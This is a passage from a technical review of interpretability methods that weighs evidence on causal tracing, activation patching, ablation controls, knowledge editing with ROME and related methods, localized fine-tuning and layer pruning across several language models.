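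Layers also adjust to each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. Additions from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those from layers further apart did not oppose each other. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction.

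Suppose layer 10 adds 2 points in some direction and layer 11 subtracts 0.8 in response. Removing layer 10 also removes that correction, so the total falls by only 1.2. Calling this self-repair would be misleading, because layer 10's net contribution was only 1.2 to begin with. Such corrections can't explain all self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, even though it has backup heads for the recipient task.

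For localisation, it makes sense to report both a layer's direct contribution and the effect of removing it. A large gap between the two shows that other layers are reacting to the removal, and path patching can then show which ones. Self-repair is a bigger problem for ranking layers with similar effects than for finding the most important components, because it is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest.

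### States the model never produces

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument against replacing states with zeros or averages because both are too far from anything the model could produce. The documentation of *reward-lens* has a similar warning about zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda extend the concern to ablation in general, because it may combine states in a way that no input could produce.

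Adding noise can disrupt the behavior being studied. On ordinary prompts for the recipient task, the three name-copying heads give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda swap the names, the heads attend to the other name in the same way. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

This makes other parts of the model look less important than they are. An earlier group of heads steers the name-copying heads away from the giver's name. Restoring this group recovered the answer fully when the researchers had swapped names (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about halfway when they had used noise (0.49). Noise even made one head in the first layer look harmful, although it helps with the task.

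Swapping words avoids most of this, but a patched run still mixes states from two different texts. An easy way to detect problems caused by this mixing is to check whether later heads attend normally after the patch, as Zhang and Nanda did.

### Scoring removal and recovery separately

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) test both directions on the same heads. Their main model is Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. Each prompt contains 200 letters, a mix of Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As and a request to answer "various" or "successful". Neither answer is correct. The researchers measure only Δ, the change in the logit difference between the two words when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

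They then look for a small set of heads that does well on two scores. Removal sets the heads' outputs at the last position to zero. Recovery replaces them with their average outputs for the other number of Bs, in both directions:

removal = 1 − |Δ after removal| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − change caused by patching| / |Δ|

A recovery score of 1 is perfect. Overshooting also lowers the score. For example, if Δ is 2 and the patch changes the logit difference by 5, recovery is −0.5.

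| Order of the letters | Δ | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| All Cs first | 1.97 | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Random | 3.18 | 7 on average | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Random heads from the same layers scored below 0.08 on both measures. Using only one measure would have selected different heads. Sets chosen for removal alone averaged 0.89 on removal but 0.65 on recovery, and sets chosen for recovery alone averaged 0.73 on removal and 0.90 on recovery.

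The order of the letters also changed the depth of the selected heads. With all Bs first, the method selected a single head in layer 10 (counted from 0). With all Cs first, it selected twelve heads in layers 11 to 20. Those twelve heads also had a recovery of 0.96 on prompts with all Bs first, so two sets of heads with no layer in common can account for the same effect almost equally well. Perhaps the later heads pass on what the head in layer 10 supplies, but these scores can't show that.

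Other sets transferred badly. The layer-10 head had a recovery of 0.07 to 0.17 on the other three orders. The heads chosen for random order scored −0.91 on prompts with all Bs first, which is worse than not patching. That score overstates the failure because Δ is so small on those prompts. The average error was about 0.46 logits, while the same heads scored 0.70 on alternating letters with a slightly larger average error of 0.51. Still, differences in the number of heads don't explain the poor transfer, because recovery ranged from −0.84 to 0.89 across orders when every set had eight heads.

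Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between attribution and intervention. Write F for the selected heads' total direct contribution to Δ. Let ε be the largest error from using F to predict the effect of removing or patching them. Then, for either score,

|score − (1 − |Δ − F| / |Δ|)| ≤ ε / |Δ|

If Δ is 2, F is 1.8 and ε is 0.2, attribution predicts a score of 0.9, and the true score is within 0.1 of that. If Δ is only 0.24, the same ε allows an error of up to 0.83, which makes the prediction nearly useless. So attribution can replace an intervention only when the effect is large compared with everything attribution leaves out, such as self-repair.

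The theorem doesn't show that ε is small in practice. In 500 sampled sets of heads per letter order, F correlated with the effect of removal at 0.84 to 0.92 and with the effect of patching at 0.76 to 0.88. These high correlations are encouraging, but they don't limit the size of the errors.

These results cover heads at the last position, not whole layers. They leave out the MLP steps, and intervening on the same heads at the letters' positions had almost no effect. A layer could be very important for reading the letters and still not appear in the table.

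### Changing the input or the answer

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) show how much the best layer depends on what one changes. They asked Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers), Mistral 7B (32 layers) and Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers) questions such as which month comes two months after January.

The input-based intervention changes the state at the word "January" by adding the average difference between the states of "February" and "January" at that layer. This should move the answer from March to April. The output-based intervention changes the state at the last position by adding the average difference in that state between prompts the model answers with "April" and prompts it answers with "March".

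The input-based version had its main effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the output-based version in the last third. Changing the number of months instead of the starting month also worked only in the earlier layers. The same pattern appeared in questions about days of the week and times on a clock. Someone who used only one of the two methods would place calendar arithmetic mostly in the earlier layers or mostly in the later ones, depending on the method.

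Haim and McNamee interpret the switch as a sharp transition from processing context to forming a prediction. That may be right, but the two interventions differ in position as well as in content. Changing "January" stops working once the necessary information has reached the last position, as in the experiment that replaced the state of "Italy" with that of "France". Changing the answer at the last position can't have much effect until an answer has started to form there. The switch is therefore fairly clear evidence of when the information has moved, but weaker evidence that the layers themselves change function. Changing the representation of the starting month at the last position would help to separate these two explanations.

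### Detecting a conflict or resolving it

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) raise a more specific objection to patching in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. Their prompts give worked examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", from which the model has to infer that "?" means addition. Changing one example to follow another rule, such as subtraction, lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across their models and tasks.

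They describe two kinds of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early to middle layers, attend strongly to one example and change their output a lot when that example is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, give the right rule less direct support when a wrong example is present. In this account, the early heads introduce the conflict and the late heads fail to resolve it.

Jiao and colleagues argue that patching can't find the heads that resolve the conflict. If the experimenter gives an early head its output from the clean run, the wrong example no longer reaches the later layers, so they have no conflict to resolve and the model answers correctly. Patching therefore flags the early head, although that head only carried the conflict. They call such results systematic false positives and, for this reason, use direct logit attribution instead. They didn't test this argument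 by running both methods.

In a toy case, an early head passes on information about one wrong example, and a late head combines the information about all the examples into an answer. The score for addition minus the score for subtraction is 4 without the wrong example and −1 with it.

| Change to the run with the wrong example | Resulting difference |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| Restore the early head | 4 |
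| Restore the late head | 4 |
| Restore the early head, but keep the late head's output as it was | −1 |

Patching flags the early head, as argued, but it also flags the late one. The result correctly shows that the answer depends on the early head, and is a false positive only if it is taken to show that this head resolves conflicts. The last row shows how patching can distinguish the two roles, since patching the early head has no effect unless the late head can respond to the change.

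Direct attribution has a similar weakness. A late head may support the right rule less because it weighs the examples badly or because it correctly passes on a summary that earlier heads distorted. Jiao and colleagues' results suggest that the second happens to some extent, because switching off the vulnerability heads reduced the top susceptible heads' susceptibility much more than switching off random heads did.

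Their ablations, which switched off 5, 8 or 10 heads of each kind in four models, also don't support ignoring the early heads. In 7 of the 12 comparisons, switching off the early heads improved performance more than switching off the late ones, although several of the differences are within the margin of error. So the argument is a good reason not to use the term "resolver" for every component that patching finds, but not a reason to avoid patching.

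### Controls for a claim about a layer

Random controls show how much damage an arbitrary change would do. In the experiments of Jiao and colleagues, switching off random heads always made performance worse, by up to 4.9 percent, so a small improvement from switching off selected heads is stronger evidence than it would be alone. The controls also have to match the claim. Li and colleagues took their random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. This comparison can show that the selected heads matter, but not that their layers do, because the controls are in those layers too. A claim about layers needs a comparison with equally wide windows of layers elsewhere in the model. Random changes of the same size within the layer are a useful second control.

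Held-out prompts guard against picking a layer by luck. Suppose none of a model's 48 layers has any real effect, and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The largest measured effect will still average about 4.5 points. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another removes this bias, provided the second set is new. Three of the four letter orders that Li and colleagues use allow only one prompt for each number of Bs, so the separate evaluation batches for those orders repeat the prompts used for selection.

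Their other tests are more informative. They tried the same heads on three other pairs of counts, and the average scores were 0.61 to 0.84 for removal and 0.69 to 0.87 for recovery. They also selected eight heads on letter prompts with yes-or-no answers and tested them on a task where the model has to judge which of two claims more reports support. Removing these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports. Part of the effect clearly carries over to the new task, but the shared heads may help to write "yes" or "no" rather than to weigh evidence.

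Because of the redundancy described above, a claim about a layer also needs patching in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a final test that corrupts everything *outside* the proposed set of components and checks whether the behaviour survives. For a claim about layers, this means replacing the outputs of all the other layers with their outputs from a corrupted prompt. The original and corrupted prompts should differ in every piece of information the task involves. Otherwise, a layer the claim leaves out may produce the same output in both runs, and the test won't show that it was needed.

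## Does finding the layer tell you where to change the model?

Many methods for correcting a model's facts assume that the weights to change are in the layer that holds the fact. Meng and colleagues built the editing method ROME on this assumption in 2022. Causal tracing had pointed them to MLP steps in the early and middle layers at the subject's last token, so ROME edits one of those steps. The edits work well, but they also work in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

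### How ROME changes a fact

ROME treats W, the last matrix in an MLP step, as a lookup table. The vector k that reaches W at the subject's last token is the key, and W k is the value that the step adds to the residual stream. The edit adds a matrix Δ so that the same key returns a new value v*:

(W + Δ) k ≈ v*

Gradient descent finds a v* that makes the model give the new answer. Suppose k is (1, 0), the old value is (1, 0) and v* is (0, 1). Adding (−1, 1) to the first column of W changes the value for this key but not the value for the key (0, 1). Real keys overlap, so the method also uses statistics from other texts to limit the damage to other facts. MEMIT, a later version, spreads the change over several neighbouring layers.

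### Tracing and edit success, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J (28 layers) completed correctly. They traced each fact with five-layer windows, then used ROME to insert a false answer, such as "Sweden" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. They repeated the edit at nine different layers and scored it by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

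rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

A large tracing effect at a layer did not predict that editing the fact there would work better. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and for most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

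ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The 94.7 percent probably reflects mainly the failure at layer 28. But the high scores can't fully explain tracing's small contribution. When Hase and colleagues added other editing methods and goals, the layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL (48 layers), with another dataset, and with scores for paraphrased prompts and for unrelated facts.

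### Making the edit more like the trace

Perhaps tracing says little about inserting a *new* fact but more about changing an old one. Hase and colleagues therefore varied the goal of the edit:

| Variant | Prompt | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Original | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing reversal | Original | Bring back the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject |
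| Fact erasure | Original | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Original | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make "Spain" likely |

Only fact forcing showed a clear positive relation. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing explained an extra 3 percent of the variance, compared with about 1.5 percent in the other variants. The noisy prompt seems to be the reason, since neither the choice of answer nor the direction of the change made much difference in those variants. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose one.

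Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing which states carry a fact during a run is a different problem from finding where an edit will change the answer. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

The residual stream makes this plausible. If layer 5 adds 3 points for "Spain", an edit that adds 6 points for "Sweden" can outweigh it at layer 3 or layer 8 as well as at layer 5, as long as later layers pass the edit on. The failure at layer 28 is also consistent with this, because ROME writes at the subject's last token, and after the final layer no attention step remains to carry the change to the last position. Fact forcing fits too, because the edit has to supply the same missing information that a restored state supplies in causal tracing. But if the difference between the questions were the full explanation, we would expect fact forcing to show a much stronger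 relation than it does.

### When researchers know where the fact is

Another possibility is that causal tracing is bad at finding facts. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Storage Is Not Strategy* by putting synthetic facts into a known set of a model's parameters and then trying to make the model forget them. Their localisation score identified the right parameters almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981. Yet the location that held the fact was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. An update through LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, gave the better result for 35 of them.

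Bad localisation therefore can't be the only problem. However, one kind of update won almost every time, so the experiment is better evidence about how to change the weights than about where to change them. Qian and colleagues also chose equally large sets of weights for two closely related unlearning objectives, and the sets had only about a quarter of their weights in common. The best place to intervene seems to depend on the planned update as well as on the fact.

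Their alternative, the Intervention Score, uses gradients to predict what that update would do to each group of weights:

score = (predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / predicted change on neutral text

The damage term is the larger of two estimates and can't fall below zero. If forgetting is 0.6, damage is 0.2 and the neutral change is 0.5, the score is 0.8. With the same number of editable weights, the full method did better than ten other selection methods in 19 of 20 comparisons, although several margins were close to zero. The full method can also revise its choice during training, which takes extra computation that the comparisons don't control for.

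### The same site in diffusion models

Park and Jo studied locating and editing in masked diffusion models. These models start with a blank answer and fill in its tokens over several steps, reading the text in both directions. Park and Jo compared LLaDA with Llama 3 8B, and Dream with Qwen2.5 7B, whose weights Dream started from.

Causal tracing effects peaked at early-to-middle MLP steps at the subject's last token in all four models. The peaks were weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts on which both models of a pair were equally confident. Park and Jo then moved a four-layer editing window through each diffusion model. Tracing and edit success had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked in layers well above the traced ones. Gradient attribution and MLP ablation both agreed with tracing in Dream (0.98), so an error specific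 to tracing is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

The 0.98 correlation is consistent with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J. Park and Jo compared average curves across layers, whereas Hase and colleagues tested whether the trace of a particular fact predicts how well an edit of that fact will work. Neighbouring windows also share three of their four layers, which smooths the curves and makes a high correlation easier to get. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by testing edits directly.

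Choosing a good location didn't guarantee a good edit. The table shows how often the edited model produced the new answer. The corrected version edits the same layers.

| Model | One-token answer | Two tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| LLaDA | 92% | 60% | 27% |
| LLaDA, corrected | – | 87% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Dream | 97% | 88% | 34% |
| Dream, corrected | – | 99% | 80% |

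The original edit optimised v* only for a completely blank answer. Once the model had filled in one token, its input no longer matched the one used to optimise v*. In LLaDA, revealing one correct token broke 33 to 53 percent of the edits that had worked on the blank answer. The correction also optimises v* on partly filled answers, which recovers most of the loss without moving the edit.

### Do traced layers beat other layers?

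Many editors still choose layers by tracing. For example, *Moir* (2026) edits the group of adjacent layers with the highest total tracing effect, and reports that instruction tuning moved the peak in a Qwen3 model by six layers. Even rewording a fact can move the peak. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris gave peaks up to eight layers apart. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses the layer using gradients for both the old and the new fact instead of tracing.

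Tracing gave a modest benefit in one direct comparison. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edited Gemma 3 either in its last three layers or in layers chosen by tracing. The success rate was 94.8 percent for the last three layers and 95.2 percent for the traced layers. On finer tests, the traced layers scored higher for carrying the edit over to related questions (75.0 against 70.9) but lower for keeping other knowledge intact (17.4 against 19.8).

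Results for removing knowledge are no more encouraging. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested four ways of locating weights or features, and none clearly beat untargeted edits. In one test, deleting the located parts lowered accuracy on the target from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before it damaged neighbouring facts about films. This was more selective than deleting random parts, clearly with one random seed but only slightly with another. The test of a feature-based method was inconclusive because its random controls were incomplete.

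A successful edit is weak evidence that researchers have found the right location unless equally well-optimised edits elsewhere fail, though researchers sometimes treat it as proof. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at each location they tested. In their example, the best edits at random locations could change behaviour as effectively as aligning the full model.

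### Training only the located parts

Another problem is that the parts of a model that matter for a task may change during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) located 800 weight matrices important to a task in Mistral-7B and trained only those. As a control, they trained 800 random matrices with the same mix of attention and MLP weights. On arithmetic, training either set beat training the whole model, but the located matrices did not do substantially better than the random ones.

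In the unlearning tests, locating the matrices helped slightly more for factual knowledge than for a skill. When the model was made to forget biology facts, the located matrices scored 0.736 on forgetting and the random ones 0.716. For the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to attention circuits shifting more during training than MLP circuits. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only one task of each kind and the gaps are small.

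In a better test, researchers first trained the whole model on arithmetic and located the important matrices, then started over and trained only those. This gave a clear advantage, which suggests that location can matter if one knows in advance which matrices the task will end up using. The method isn't practical, because it requires completing the training that localisation was supposed to replace.

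### Freezing the layers where the answer forms

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, use localisation to decide which layers *not* to train. Their tool, LayerTracer, applies the logit lens after every layer and records the probability P of the token the model finally predicts. Apart from a tiny constant, it scores each layer by

ratio = |P(l) − P(l−1)| / P(l)

The ratio was highest in deep layers of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so Wu and colleagues call these the layers where the model executes the task. But the formula never gives a rise a score above 1, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.05 scores 11. High values may therefore come partly from layers that briefly suppress the answer.

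To compute its other score, LayerTracer sets the context's hidden states to zero after each layer and measures how abruptly the effect on the output changes between layers. These changes were largest in shallow layers. Wu and colleagues infer that shallow layers are more open to training, but the test measures reliance on the context rather than the effect of changing weights.

They then continued training Qwen3-0.6B on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text and tested it on two sets of multiple-choice exams:

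| Trained part | C-Eval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow half | 29.4% | 28.3% |
| Deep half | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| All layers | 26.6% | 25.1% |

The two halves had about the same number of trainable parameters and took similar times to train (112 and 107 hours). The comparison doesn't include random or alternating layers, though, and all the scores are near the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The result favours the shallow half in this small model, but it doesn't show that LayerTracer was needed to find it. Someone could have used the same curves to argue for training the deep layers, where the answer forms.

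### Fine-tuning one stage of the model

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) train the layers that seem to limit performance. They first compare hidden states for the same question in different languages. The states grow more similar in the early layers, stay similar in the middle and diverge near the end. Shao and colleagues call these stages conceptualisation, reasoning and textualisation. They label a reasoning layer "idle" if it hardly changes the direction of the hidden state.

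The stage to train is chosen by comparing two runs for each stage. The first run reduces the numerical precision of that stage's weights, and the second reduces the precision of all the other weights instead. The stage with the largest difference in accuracy between its two runs is then trained. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, this selected the first two layers for school maths, with a difference of 3.1 points against 2.0 for the active reasoning layers. The individual accuracies varied by 1.0 to 2.6 points between random seeds, so the choice was far from certain.

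| Trained stage | Layers, logic / maths | Logic (ProofWriter) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualisation | 0–1 / 0–1 | 37.3% | 74.0% |
| Active reasoning | 2–19 / 2–21 | 57.7% | 67.9% |
| Idle reasoning | 20–29 / 22–29 | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Textualisation | 30–31 / 30–31 | 46.4% | 56.5% |
| All layers | 0–31 / 0–31 | 56.1% | 67.8% |

The logic result compares stages that differ in how much of the model is trained, because the best stage has 18 layers and two of the others have only two. The maths result is much better evidence. Training the first two layers beat training the last two by 17.5 points, and also beat training 20 layers in the middle. Still, other pairs of layers might have done just as well.

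Shao and colleagues did compare their method with AdaLoRA using the same number of trainable weights, which AdaLoRA spreads over all layers. Their method outperformed AdaLoRA in seven of eight combinations of model and task. But AdaLoRA also uses a different training procedure, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole gap. Training randomly chosen layers with Shao and colleagues' procedure and the same number of weights would isolate the effect of layer choice.

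### Is preference tuning confined to a few layers?

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) argues that tuning a model towards answers people prefer acts mainly through a few middle layers. Using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, Chaudhury copied hidden states from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers, counted from 0) into the base version, one layer at a time, and measured how much more probable the preferred answer became relative to the rejected one. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers. A regression designed to keep only a few predictors gave a non-zero weight only to layer 8.

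That regression is weak evidence for a single crucial layer. The weight was negative (−0.18), so a larger difference between the two models at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. This kind of regression also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest, and neighbouring layers are usually correlated. Chaudhury describes the tuned model as a product of supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate preference training. The patching result suggests that middle-layer states can carry much of the difference between these two models. But the study didn't train layer 8 alone or compare it with other layers using equal resources, so it gives no direct evidence about which layers to tune.

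### Removing layers that seem to do little

People who prune models look for layers the model can do without. A common shortcut scores each layer by how much it turns the hidden state:

relevance = 1 − cos(input, output)

This is close to the test that Shao and colleagues use for idle layers. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) shows why it can fail. Suppose a layer changes (10, 0) to (10, 0.1). Its relevance is only 0.00005, but if a later layer multiplies the second number by 100, the 0.1 becomes 10, as large as the first number. The paper also proves that, for any dataset of distinct inputs, one can construct a transformer that answers every input correctly but gets every one wrong without its least "relevant" layer, however low that layer's score.

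A milder version occurs in real models. Layer 16 of OLMo (32 layers) has a low relevance score, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 66 percent on average across ten datasets. The correlation between a layer's score and the change in accuracy after its removal was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where a score that predicted the change perfectly would give −1. The similarity ranking put layers at the wrong exact rank in 93.8 percent of cases, hardly better than the 96.4 percent expected from a random ranking of the 28 layers compared.

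Hinostroza and colleagues propose measuring the loss of accuracy directly. They remove the least important layer or step, then measure again before removing the next, because each removal can change how much the other layers matter. With a quarter of Llama 3 8B removed for each task separately, this method kept an average accuracy of 67.5 percent, compared with 59.5 percent for cosine similarity and 70.0 percent for the full model. Both methods produced models of the same size, but its search took 4.6 hours on average, compared with 9 minutes for cosine similarity. When one pruned model served all the tasks, accuracy also depended heavily on the test data, at 65.0 percent with data from all the tasks and 50.2 percent with general web text.

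When a quarter of the model was removed, retraining eliminated most of the difference between direct measurement and cosine similarity. They scored 60.5 and 59.6 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and removing a random quarter was competitive with both. When half the model was removed, the scores after retraining were 42.2 for direct measurement, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random removal. The long search is therefore hard to justify for a small cut followed by retraining, but worthwhile for a large one.
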